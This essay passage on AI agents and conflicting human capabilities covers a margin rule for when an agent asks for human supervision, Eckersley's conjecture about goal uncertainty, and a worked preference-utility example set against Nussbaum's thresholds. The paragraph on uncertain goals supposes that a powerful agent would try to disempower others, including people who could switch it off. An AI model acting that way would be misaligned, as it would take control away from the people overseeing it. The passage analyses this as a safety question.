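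Under one of Eckersley's decision rules, the agent takes the action most likely to be best if its probability of being best exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin. Otherwise, the agent asks for supervision. With a margin of 30 percentage points, the agent would act if it judged two actions 70 and 30 per cent likely to be best, but would ask for supervision at 60 and 40 per cent.

Asking has practical limits. In Stein's example, all four people lose years of life if nobody answers in time, so people would have to choose a default in advance. An agent responsible for a whole country would face too many conflicts to refer each one, so people would have to decide by type of case, which again requires public weights. Eckersley also warns that human supervisors often miss important ethical principles. People's answers can also depend on how the agent describes the options. If it had asked Indian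 parents to choose between wages and school, it would have left out the midday meal. Its report should include the cause of the conflict and any solutions that only other people could carry out.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents are safer when they are uncertain about their goals. On this view, an agent that is certain of an open-ended goal will nearly always try to disempower others, while an uncertain agent will do so only if others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. Eckersley offers no proof, and the exception may apply in many cases, since people who can switch an agent off threaten almost any objective it might have.

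### One scale for everything

When capabilities conflict, an AI that maximizes preferences can always choose between them without asking. London and Heidari point out that designers who represent a person's wellbeing with a utility function assume that every part of a life fits on a single scale, and that trading any part for another is not wrong in itself.

Suppose the person with 16 units to divide has preferences that fit this formula, where h is her health and e her education:

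U = 2√h + √e

The maximizer gives her 12.8 units of health, which is more than the minimum, and 3.2 of education, which is less than a third of the minimum. This may be the right answer if she knows what schooling could do for her, but if she has never seen it help anyone like her, the formula partly reflects her deprivation. Stein rejects Nussbaum's view that it is wrong to give weight to preferences shaped by deprivation, so the two would disagree about whether the maximizer had made a mistake.

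Stein also argues that Nussbaum herself relies on a common scale. If any gain below a threshold outranks any gain above one, even in a different capability, then her theory does compare capabilities, and it gives gains below a threshold infinitely more weight.

This seems right, and a threshold agent also needs a further comparison when it has to choose between two shortfalls. But a count or shortfall target needs such comparisons only while someone is below a minimum, whereas a preference maximizer needs them for every choice. Because billions of people are below some minimum today, a threshold agent would now need them nearly as often.
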